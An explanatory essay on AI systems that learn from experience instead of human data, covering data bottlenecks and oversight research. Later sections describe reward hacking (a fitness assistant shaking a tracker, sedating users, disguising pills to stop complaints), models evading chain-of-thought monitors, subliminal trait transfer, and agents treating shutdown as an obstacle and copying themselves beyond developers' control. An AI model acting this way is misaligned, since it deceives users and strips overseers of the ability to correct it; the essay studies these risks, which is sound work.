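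Continuous learning has a problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new example damages what a network already knew. Sutton said this was "totally curable" with two changes. The first gives each connection in the network its own learning speed, so that most connections barely change after a new example. The second, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a few little-used units with new ones that have random settings. Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks, and that continual backpropagation preserves it. This result doesn't show that forgetting is curable, because losing the ability to learn new tasks is a different problem from forgetting old ones.

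Javed acknowledged that the 20-watt goal is impossible with current hardware but thought it could be feasible in five to ten years. Oak Lab was still at its earliest stages when Nichols (2026) reported its launch in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Neither company has shown that an agent can learn a broad range of useful skills without human data, or that its method can match a leading language model at general work.

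### Davidson's case that data would cause only a delay

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks a superintelligence could overcome its dependence on human data fairly quickly. He gives his reasons in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He expects AI to match human researchers at AI research first, then improve its own software faster and faster inside a data centre, which he calls a software intelligence explosion. He expects AI to learn most other jobs in the economy only after that.

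Davidson distinguishes three ways in which a shortage of data could slow this down:

- **Quantity:** AI needs more data of a kind it already has, such as more coding exercises of the same difficulty.
- **Quality:** AI needs better examples of skills that its data already covers, such as clearer solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- **Coverage:** AI needs data about skills that are missing altogether, such as how to operate a particular factory machine.

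All three could delay the automation of AI research. Davidson says that limits on data quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. However, he expects quantity to matter little during the explosion, because better software achieves the same ability with less computation and data, and researchers can reuse a dataset across many experiments.

Davidson expects data quality to matter more. Developers currently improve data by extracting what people already know, for example by removing bad pages or paying experts for demonstrations. He calls the best data they can easily get this way the human-quality ceiling. To go above it, an AI would have to make better examples than any person could supply. It could spend a long time on each problem and train its successor to reach the same answer quickly, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to imitate the results of its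 search. This would be harder than buying demonstrations, but Davidson notes that data has been approaching the ceiling in many fields. If progress in those fields has not slowed, the ceiling's effect may be small.

The problem with coverage comes from new ideas. Current models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invented a better design, its successors would have only a few papers to learn from, and might understand it less well than human researchers would. Davidson calls this disadvantage a paradigm tax. An AI could make up for it by generating a large and varied set of examples that use the new design, or by finding a way to learn from fewer examples. Davidson would be surprised if problems with quality and coverage together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

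Learning ordinary jobs would still require data from the physical world. Davidson argues that an AI could need much less of this data if it first invented a more efficient learning algorithm. A learning algorithm can work well on new tasks even though the networks it trains often do not. AlphaZero's chess network cannot play Go, but the same algorithm can train a new network that can. The transformer was designed for text and also works for images and sound. Human brains evolved to help people survive as hunters, and some people now use them to learn string theory.

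An experiment published in *Nature* in 2025 supports this argument. Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind used a program to discover a reinforcement-learning algorithm from the experience of many agents playing 57 Atari games. The algorithm also did very well on ProcGen, a set of games that played no part in its discovery. But ProcGen is much more similar to Atari games than nursing or plumbing is.

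Davidson's own examples also support his case less than they first appear to. AlphaZero's search needs exact rules and a full view of the board, so it cannot play poker without major changes. Brains evolved in the physical world for hundreds of millions of years before anyone used one for string theory, whereas algorithms developed in a data centre would have to move from digital tasks to physical ones, such as factory work. Davidson does propose testing new algorithms on a few physical tasks as well as many digital ones. This would help developers notice a failure, but they might then need many more physical trials to fix it.

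Once AI has a good learning algorithm, Davidson thinks people could collect the data quickly. If 1,000 workers in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would provide

1,000 × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years

of experience, which he rounds to 300. He guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

The calculation is correct, but 333 years of parallel experience is different from one long career. If 1,000 gardeners in England made recordings from January to April, the AI would have centuries of gardening experience, but the recordings wouldn't include an apple harvest. Nor would any recording show both a decision and its results if the results took longer than four months to appear. Older records could fill some of these gaps, but they rarely show what the person saw and did at each moment.

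### Whether progress would keep accelerating

Davidson's conclusion depends on the argument that losing human data makes each improvement harder by roughly the same amount, so if each improvement would otherwise have taken less time than the one before, it still will.

Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes 75% as long as the last. If human data runs out and every improvement takes 50% longer, the times increase from 12, 9 and 6.75 months to 18, 13.5 and about 10.1. Each is still 75% of the previous one, so, as Davidson concludes, progress would slow once when the human data ran out and then accelerate again.

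The conclusion is less certain if the handicap changes over time. In the third row below, the handicap makes the first improvement take 1.5 times as long, and that multiplier grows by 40% at each later step. In the last row, every improvement needs an extra three months to collect real data, however good the AI is.

| Handicap | 1st improvement | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
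| Always 50% longer | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Grows by 40% each time | 18 | 18.9 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 21.9 |
| Always three extra months | 15 | 12 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 6.8 |

Progress slows down with the growing handicap. With the fixed delay, each improvement still comes faster than the last but always takes at least three months, so the tenth would take about 3.9 months instead of 0.9.

The handicap could grow as an AI moves further from human knowledge, because old text becomes less relevant and the AI's mistakes become harder to detect. R-Zero, for example, trained on a growing share of its own mistakes. But it had no outside check on its answers, whereas an AI that changes a training method can run the new version and measure the result. A more capable AI might also become better at making data, which would shrink the handicap.

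Davidson discusses another threat to acceleration, which he counts as a shortage of computation. Forecasters often use a number r, which says how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does the research and its effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long, so progress accelerates. With r = 0.75, each takes about 26% longer. Davidson says that r might be only half as high as past progress suggests, because some improvements to algorithms work only when developers also use more computation and data. He accepts that this could very plausibly prevent the explosion.

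Better human data might have raised estimates of r in a similar way. Davidson thinks it plausible that much of the measured progress in algorithms came from better data. If so, r might be lower for an AI that has to improve algorithms without better human data. A lower r would be more serious than a constant handicap, because it could change whether progress accelerates at all.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

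Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that AI could become good at most work from inside a data centre. He published *The Goodhart Singularity* in May 2026, four months before Davidson's essay, so he was responding to the general idea rather than to Davidson's version. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI would keep improving its test scores without getting much better at real tasks.

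Reed argues that most text describes work without recording how people do it. Programs are an exception because their text is the work itself. For other jobs, he compares current training to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of chess games. He says Claude can write good strategy advice for Dominion, a popular card game with plenty of such advice online, but isn't great at playing it.

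A more efficient learning algorithm would not help if there were nothing to learn from. Reed thinks this is true of many important tasks, such as negotiating with an armed group. He probably overstates the point, since most work leaves some trace in emails, drafts and accounts, and a model may be able to combine skills from several fields. But these traces often don't show which options a person rejected, or why.

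Much skill is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but find it hard to explain. Reed told Transformer that even AI research depends on such skills, including choosing promising experiments and running enormous computer clusters. He imagined every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and answering an AI's questions. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that their first attempt would fail and that they would then need time to learn how to use this new kind of data, so Davidson's four months would cover only the recording.

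Dwarkesh Patel also thinks AI will need a huge number of expert demonstrations in every field, and Transformer cites the slow development of self-driving cars as further evidence of such delays.

Some data depends on choices that people have not yet made. Reed argues that no simulation can reveal exactly which products customers will buy, because their preferences appear only when they have something to choose from. This limits what an AI can learn in advance, but human companies have the same problem. Like them, an AI could test a product on a few customers, and it might learn more from the results. Waiting for those results would slow its progress toward becoming better than people at business, but would not prevent it.

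### How much practice a new job would take

Davidson and Reed both expect AI to need some data from real work. They disagree mainly about sample efficiency on real tasks, meaning how much of this data an AI would need to match an experienced person.

We can compare their views using Davidson's 1,000 workers. If a person needs five years to become good at a job, the number of workers who would have to make recordings for four months depends on how much more experience the AI needs than the person does.

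| Experience the AI needs, compared with a person | Total experience | Workers recording for four months |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 5 years | 15 |
| 67 times as much | About 333 years | 1,000 |
| 1,000 times as much | 5,000 years | 15,000 |
| 50,000 times as much | 250,000 years | 750,000 |

Davidson expects AI to learn at least as efficiently as people by the end of the explosion, so 1,000 workers would leave a large margin for error. If AI still needed 50,000 times as much experience as a person, the plan might be possible for nurses, because the United States has more than three million of them, but not for people who design chip factories.

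Current models appear closer to the last row when they learn from nothing. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Olmo 3's pretraining mix had tens of thousands of times as many. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Olmo 3 also learned far more facts than any child knows. Pretrained models, like people, also don't have to start each new job from nothing. According to Transformer, a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, but has already spent more than 15 years learning how objects and people behave.

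It is unclear how quickly this is improving. Reed cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute much of the progress in models' efficiency to better data rather than better algorithms. Davidson is also unsure whether AI will match people when trained from scratch. He thinks the most promising alternatives include learning on the job from recent experience, which already takes far fewer examples than training, and generating synthetic data from a few real cases.

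Researchers could test this by giving successive models a real job that was absent from their training data and measuring how much experience each needed to reach a professional standard. A rapid fall in that amount across many kinds of job would be strong evidence for Davidson's view, while a fall only in coding and mathematics would make Reed's more convincing. Neither doubts that superintelligence is possible, and a delay of several years would fit Reed's argument.

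### If people refused to cooperate

Davidson's four-month estimate assumes the whole world works together to collect the data. People could refuse to help in several ways, with very different effects.

| What AI needs | Who controls it | Likely effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Text that is already public | Developers and archives, which have copies | Little effect on training |
| Expert demonstrations and environments | Specialists and their employers | Slower progress on the skills concerned |
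| Records of real work | Companies and governments | AI has to learn from its own deployments |
| Sensors, robots and laboratories | Manufacturers, hospitals, research institutes and other owners | Fewer new measurements and experiments |
| Chips and electricity | Cloud companies, chipmakers and power companies | Training slows or stops |

Companies have good reason to keep their records private, because an AI trained on them could help competitors. Davidson thinks AI companies could still get the records by paying more than they are worth to their owner, or by training a separate AI that only the owner could use. He acknowledges that some owners might still refuse, that employees might resist their own replacement and that companies might not trust the AI developer. But he thinks that once one company in a competitive industry agreed, its rivals would find it hard to refuse.

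Reed draws the opposite lesson, that people who hold valuable data have more power than they realise and should use it. He cites Ukraine as an example and thinks Europe's industrial and scientific records could give it similar influence. AI companies might respond by entering an industry themselves and collecting their own data, but they would then need customers, premises and equipment, which take time and money to acquire.

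The power a company gets from supplying data is partly temporary. After selling its recordings, it usually cannot remove what a trained model has learned from them, and once the model can do the job, few new recordings may be needed. A data centre's owner keeps its power for as long as the AI cannot run elsewhere.

Ineffable Intelligence wants to avoid human data, but it still depends on another company for computing. In June 2026 it chose Google Cloud to supply its infrastructure, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Google disconnected the machines, Ineffable would have to stop training until it found others.

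The owners of this infrastructure may not want to refuse, since they earn money from training and a competitor could replace them. They may also not know what they are supporting. For example, a laboratory that sells experiments online could test a material for an AI that ordered through a human customer, and nobody at the laboratory would have a reason to refuse.

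## Experiments on what overseers can see and change

A company that trains a model on human text can search the text, delete parts of it and add to it. It can also read the reasoning the model later writes in a human language. These methods give people some oversight, meaning the ability to see what a system learns and does, and to correct or stop it. Recent experiments have measured how well the methods work, mostly on models much smaller than the leading ones. Nobody has tried the methods on a capable system that learned without human data, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of how much oversight people would lose with such a system.

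### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether developers could keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject by filtering its training text. They chose knowledge related to biological weapons and measured it with a set of multiple-choice questions that experts had designed as a harmless substitute. Each of their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter had two stages:

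1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each one was to contain the unwanted knowledge.

The strictest version skipped the second-stage classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

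Always choosing the longest of the four options got 46% of the original questions right, so a good score did not prove that a model knew the subject. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the team showed the model each option separately and compared the probabilities it gave them. The models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance on this second test, and their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

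The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of text about the subject. The models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge the team had tried to suppress after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles also undid the suppression, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

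This is good evidence that leaving knowledge out is easier than removing it later. However, 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to do this much training could probably do more, but they expect good text on the subject to be harder to get than computing power.

The filter also did not affect the models' ability to use information. When the team included a passage containing the answer, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well on the questions.

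### Why a text filter would not prevent rediscovery

An experiment can supply a missing fact just as a passage can. Let F be the fact, T the filtered text and O the results of a system's own experiments. The total information the system can get about F is

I(F; T, O) = I(F; T) + I(F; O | T)

The first term on the right is how much the text reveals about the fact, and the second is how much the experiments add for a system that already knows the text. A perfect filter reduces the first term to zero, but the experiments can still reveal the whole fact.

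If a filter removed every mention of a material's melting point, a system with a furnace could still find it by testing samples. It would need at most ten tests to choose among 1,024 possible temperatures, and perhaps fewer, since the remaining text would probably include the melting points of similar materials.

O'Brien and colleagues did not test this, because their models only answered questions. A filter could still cause a long delay if the missing knowledge had taken people decades to discover, and a system without laboratory equipment might never recover it. But the filter's protection would depend on what the system could measure, which matters much less for a model that only reads.

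Sensor data would also be harder to filter. Evo 2's developers could leave certain viruses out of the model's DNA training data because biologists had already recorded which organism each genome came from. Camera recordings contain no words for a blocklist to match, so a filter would need another model to recognise dangerous content, and that model would probably have learned this from human labels.

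### Changing behaviour through text

Filtering has been less reliable for behaviour than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made the finished models easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. They suspect filtering works on precise facts from a few documents, while a model can be rude or cooperate with a harmful request without any such facts. A model may even need some examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid.

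Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied the effect of training on text that describes how AI systems behave. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other.

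The team then asked the models to choose between two actions in each of thousands of situations. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from the people who test it. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

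| Training text | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect, and it extended to situations they did not cover. The effect of the negative documents is less certain. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action 50% of the time, so scores of 45% and 51% could partly reflect a model with no clear preference.

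Much of the difference remained after the models learned to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on positive documents. Surprisingly, the model trained on negative documents also did better than the ordinary one at this stage. Clear examples of bad behaviour may have made it easier for later training to discourage it.

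Developers could use this method without retraining a model from scratch. Adding positive documents only during the last 1% of the base model's training lowered the final rate to 15.2%, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. The three versions of the method lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Tice and colleagues tested models by having them choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task. They also did not use the kind of reinforcement learning that leading developers now rely on. They found that positive documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in general.

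The experiment also suggests that some of what people write about AI teaches models to behave badly, since removing ordinary discussion of AI reduced bad choices from 45% to 31%. The same kind of text may explain why a model in Absolute Zero wrote about outsmarting humans. A system that learned from less human text might pick up fewer of these ideas.

A system trained without human data would also be harder to influence with documents about well-behaved AI. Language models wrote the documents used in these experiments, so the method does not need much new human writing, but it does need a system that learns from language. A system trained only on camera recordings could not learn anything from a story about a well-behaved AI. Its developers would have to shape its behaviour another way, and these experiments provide no evidence about how well that would work.

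### Traits hidden in model-made data

Developers who replace human text with text from another model can still read it, but reading may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example. A developer instructs one model to be obsessed with cats and has it continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. The developer then trains a second model only on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model may choose cats.

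Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in some OpenAI models, but their attempts to transfer traits between models with different starting points failed. They concluded that the teacher and student had to share a base model. A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why a shared base would help. Suppose both models start with the same settings, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ to those settings. The student then trains to copy the teacher's outputs. At first, the outputs differ by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes when each setting changes. If training reduces the squared difference, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

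Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

If the student starts with the same settings as the teacher, its first step cannot point away from the teacher's change, whatever the outputs are about. It can point away if the starting settings differ.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that sharing a base model helps a teacher pass a trait to a student but isn't necessary. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and measured how likely the students were to name that animal. They compared these students with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. Most of the experiments used Pythia, a family of small research models.

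| What the teacher and student had in common | Students that scored above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia base model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting settings, but not the order of their training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia design, but neither starting settings nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Neither model family nor design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

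Transfer between different models was usually weak, but the largest gain in the third row was 61 percentage points. In a different training method, the student writes text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Students trained this way acquired the preference under every condition, and sharing a base with the teacher no longer gave a consistent advantage.

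The team also replaced the teachers' lists with random lists in which each number appeared about as often as in the originals. The random lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A statistical check might therefore detect part of the signal that a human reader would miss, at least in some models.

Overseers could also inspect the student instead of the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the changes to a student's settings, without access to its training data. It also notes that earlier studies could not distinguish a student that had learned to love owls from one that had only become more likely to mention them.

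*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a small model's parameters. Their evidence covers only harmless preferences and comes mostly from a model with 160 million parameters. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after so much training that the students had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

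Direct measurements of the world should not have this problem, because no teacher produced them. The problem could return if developers used an earlier model to select recordings, generate simulated scenes or score a robot's attempts.

### The cost of reviewing recordings

People would need a lot of time to watch the recordings that robots learn from. Generalist AI said it trained its robot model on 270,000 hours of them. If a reviewer works 2,000 hours a year, watching everything once would take

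270,000 / 2,000 = 135 person-years

The company would also need about as many full-time reviewers as robot operators to keep up with new recordings. Reviewing the original collection at $50 an hour would cost $13.5 million, which a large developer could afford.

Reading text takes even longer. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 147,000 working years to read the roughly 4.4 trillion words in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Developers oversee training text by searching it rather than reading it all, and O'Brien and colleagues filtered their collection in about a day and a half on 80 chips. With recordings, developers would mainly lose this ability to search for words. A model could first describe each recording in words, but people would then see only what that model noticed.

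Reviewers can find common problems by watching a small random sample. If one hour in 1,000 shows a robot handling a knife dangerously, reviewers who watch 3,000 random hours have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. Watching that much would take one person 18 months. But if only three hours in the whole collection contain the problem, reviewers would have to watch about 63% of the collection for the same chance, which would take 85 person-years.

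Finding a bad recording also doesn't show developers what a model learned from it. This is easier to study with simulated experience than with human text, because developers can rerun a simulation but can't rerun the events that led someone to write a web page. Suppose a simulated robot knocks over a cup. If the simulator saved its state, developers can return to the moment before the accident, move the cup and see whether the robot still hits it. They can repeat this a thousand times with different cups.

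Researchers did something similar when they deleted beliefs from the Eko agents' notes. This was easy partly because the agents wrote in English. If a system stores what it has learned only in its network's settings, developers can still replay a situation and see what it does, but they may not be able to find the belief responsible.

Developers can show a new model the same recording of events in the physical world and compare its prediction with what happened, but the recording can't show what would have happened after a different action. To find that out, they need another real trial or a simulator they trust.

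### When reasoning becomes hard to read

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. People can read it for signs of mistakes or bad intentions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a useful test of whether this reasoning stays readable without human examples to guide it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model by reinforcement learning, starting directly from a base model. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model put its reasoning in the right place, not on how it reasoned. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

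DeepSeek made the next model, DeepSeek-R1, easier to read in several ways:

- **Examples.** The company first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), they included some of R1-Zero's own reasoning, which people had corrected.
- **A reward for consistent language.** During reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. For example, if 900 of 1,000 words were in English when English was required, the reward was 0.9.
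- **Filtering.** DeepSeek then had the model generate solutions to many problems. It kept about 600,000 training examples after removing those with wrong answers, mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning.

The human-style examples initially lowered the model's score on AIME, a mathematics test, to 59.0%. The score recovered to 74.0% after reinforcement learning, and the finished model scored 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero. The language reward on its own reduced performance slightly. So DeepSeek could make the reasoning readable without a lasting loss on this test, but it needed human judgement and extra training.

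Like Olmo 3 RL-Zero, R1-Zero started from a base model trained on human text, in this case 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek thinks the language mixing may have happened because most of this text was in English or Chinese. Even when the reasoning was hard to follow, the model still used human languages. A system that had never learned a human language would have no reason to think in words that people know.

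### Why reasoning might stop being monitorable

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations published the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that developers should use AI models' written reasoning to oversee them, but should not assume that this will remain possible.

A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them again. Suppose a model has 60 layers and can complete one step per layer. A calculation with 600 steps, each depending on the last, would require at least ten passes through the model, with some written record between them.

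Some of the reasoning on hard problems must therefore appear in the text, but people may not understand it. Korbak and colleagues think people usually can, because models learn from human language during pretraining and tend to keep using words in the ordinary way. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to preserve ordinary usage, so Korbak and colleagues warn that a shift away from human data might make reasoning harder to monitor. They cite earlier experiments in which language models trained on outcomes drifted from readable English.

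Training the reasoning directly can cause a different problem, because a model might learn to write reasoning that looks good but less accurately records how it reached its answer. DeepSeek's language reward affected only the choice of language, which seems less risky than rewarding the model for appearing honest, but making reasoning more readable doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly distinguishes legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) from coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning that matters). R1-Zero's obvious problem was legibility, but a model could also write clear English and leave out the most important part of its reasoning.

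Korbak and colleagues' paper is mainly an argument about what could happen, and they acknowledge that written reasoning is already incomplete. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. The model card called the decrease "substantial" and reported it across most lengths of output, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

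When instructed in tests to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said it found no evidence of messages hidden inside unrelated text, and that its findings came largely from these artificial tests. It concluded that developers need ways to check a model's behaviour without relying on its written reasoning.

OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of its coding agent, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often in Astra. This is encouraging, but lower monitorability could explain part of the improvement if the monitors relied on the models' reasoning. If two models each misbehaved 100 times, and a monitor caught 80 cases from one and 40 from the other, the second would appear to misbehave half as often. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better at staying within its authorised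 scope, which testers can judge at least partly from its actions.

It is unclear whether a smaller share of human data contributed to the decrease. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used a new architecture in which part of the reasoning is not in natural language, a change that could make a model harder to monitor even if its training data stayed the same. Several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist and a co-author of the position paper, said the original report about the architecture had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the method.

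To separate these causes, a developer could train several models with the same architecture but different amounts of human data, then measure how often a monitor detects the same kinds of misbehaviour in each. Tice and colleagues used this approach to study text about AI, but their models were too small for the long tasks where monitoring matters most.

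## Rewards from the environment and the points where people can intervene

Developers who cannot read a system's reasoning can still choose what earns it a reward. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come mainly from measurements of the environment and think a small amount of human feedback could keep such a system on course. The main objection is that a measurement can improve while what it is meant to represent gets worse.

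### Grounded rewards

Experts usually rate a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it limits how well the assistant can perform, because the assistant cannot discover a strategy that its rater undervalues. A sceptical doctor might give a low score to an unusual exercise plan that would have worked very well, and training would then discourage it.

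A grounded reward depends on what happens after the advice. For a health goal, it could combine the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. For a language tutor, it could come from exam results, and for a system looking for a stronger material, from strength tests. People can also provide grounded rewards, for example by reporting how a cake tasted instead of judging the recipe.

Users have different goals, so one fixed signal would make a poor general assistant. Silver and Sutton suggest making the reward function a neural network that receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single number. A simple version would be

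r = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

where each m is a measurement and each w is a weight. Learning then happens at two levels. The agent learns to get a high r with the current weights, while the user's reports of satisfaction gradually change the weights. If a user complained of exhaustion, for example, the weight on sleep might rise and the weight on steps might fall. A tracker that takes a reading every minute produces 10,080 readings a week, so a user who gave one rating a week could direct a large amount of learning.

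Silver and Sutton only sketch this process. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post that agrees with most of their predictions, points out that they do not explain which signal should take priority when two conflict or what would prevent the agent from exploiting the reward.

### Silver and Sutton on safety

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that pursues a goal for months gives people fewer opportunities to intervene, and a system that moves away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

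Silver and Sutton also expect three safety benefits. First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when its hardware fails or society changes, and it might notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and stop. Second, people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent was making too many paperclips, for instance, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise each other's goals when somebody games the system, and they say that such corrections do not guarantee perfect alignment. Third, AI self-improvement may be slowed by the time it takes to gain physical experience, such as the results of a drug trial.

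These benefits are less reliable than they sound. *Experience Is More Than Reward* notes that an agent that can recognise concern can also learn which actions make people intervene, and hide those actions. If a user complains that an assistant orders sleeping pills, the assistant can end the complaints either by no longer ordering the pills or by having them delivered in a vitamin bottle. A reward function that receives only the complaints cannot distinguish between these cases.

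Physical experience is slow to gather, but this does little to limit a system that learns from code, mathematics or simulators. The slowness also delays the evidence people need to correct a reward. If a diet increases the risk of heart disease after 20 years, neither the agent nor the user will see the problem in this month's readings.

### A health assistant and a paint shaker

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend), replied to Silver and Sutton within weeks. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but argues that nobody knows how to write a safe reward function for it. One of his examples is a fitness assistant rewarded for the steps recorded by a wearable tracker. It could earn more reward by taking the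 tracker from the user and attaching it to a paint shaker.

We can test the proposal on a simple version of this assistant. It earns one point for every 1,000 steps the tracker records and one for every hour of sleep. The shaker produces two steps a second for eight hours. The last column shows what happens if the developers notice the problem and stop counting steps after 10,000.

| Plan | Steps recorded | Hours of sleep recorded | Reward | Reward with the limit |
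|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5,000 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Coach the user well | 8,000 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Shake the tracker | 57,600 | 6.5 | 64.1 | 16.5 |
| Shake the tracker and sedate the user | 57,600 | 10 | 67.6 | 20 |

Good coaching is the only plan that improves the user's health, but both plans that use the shaker get a higher reward. The limit makes the difference much smaller, but the same plan still gets the highest reward. The assistant would need to shake the tracker for only 83 minutes a day.

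The user would probably notice the missing tracker and complain, and the weight on steps might fall to zero. The reward would then depend only on sleep, so sedation would earn 10 points and coaching 7.5. Byrnes compares the set of possible weights to a snake pit, because a clever way of choosing among reward functions doesn't help if they all lead to dangerous behaviour. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward would give the assistant a reason to pressure the user into reporting satisfaction.

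An assistant that can only send messages could not do most of this, but it could recommend wearing the tracker on the hand the user moves more, which tends to record extra steps. It might also recommend a beta blocker, a drug that lowers heart rate without improving fitness. User feedback would correct some of these mistakes, mainly the ones users notice.

A more capable assistant is also more likely to find such plans. If one plan in 1,000 exploits the tracker, an assistant that considers 10 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one, while one that considers 10,000 is almost certain to. People who test the weaker assistant could therefore wrongly conclude that the reward is safe.

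### When switching off stops working

Developers usually deal with these failures by turning the agent off, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes accepts that this works today and will for a while, but he expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle. Such an agent might behave well until it had copied itself to a computer the developers did not control.

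A correct reward function might not prevent this. Many reinforcement-learning agents choose plans with a value function, a learned estimate of future reward. The estimate can be accurate in familiar situations but wrong about a new kind of plan. The agent would normally learn from its mistake, but that would be too late if the plan was to escape or to edit its own reward function. Byrnes gives the human example of people who avoid an addictive drug that their brains would reward them for taking.

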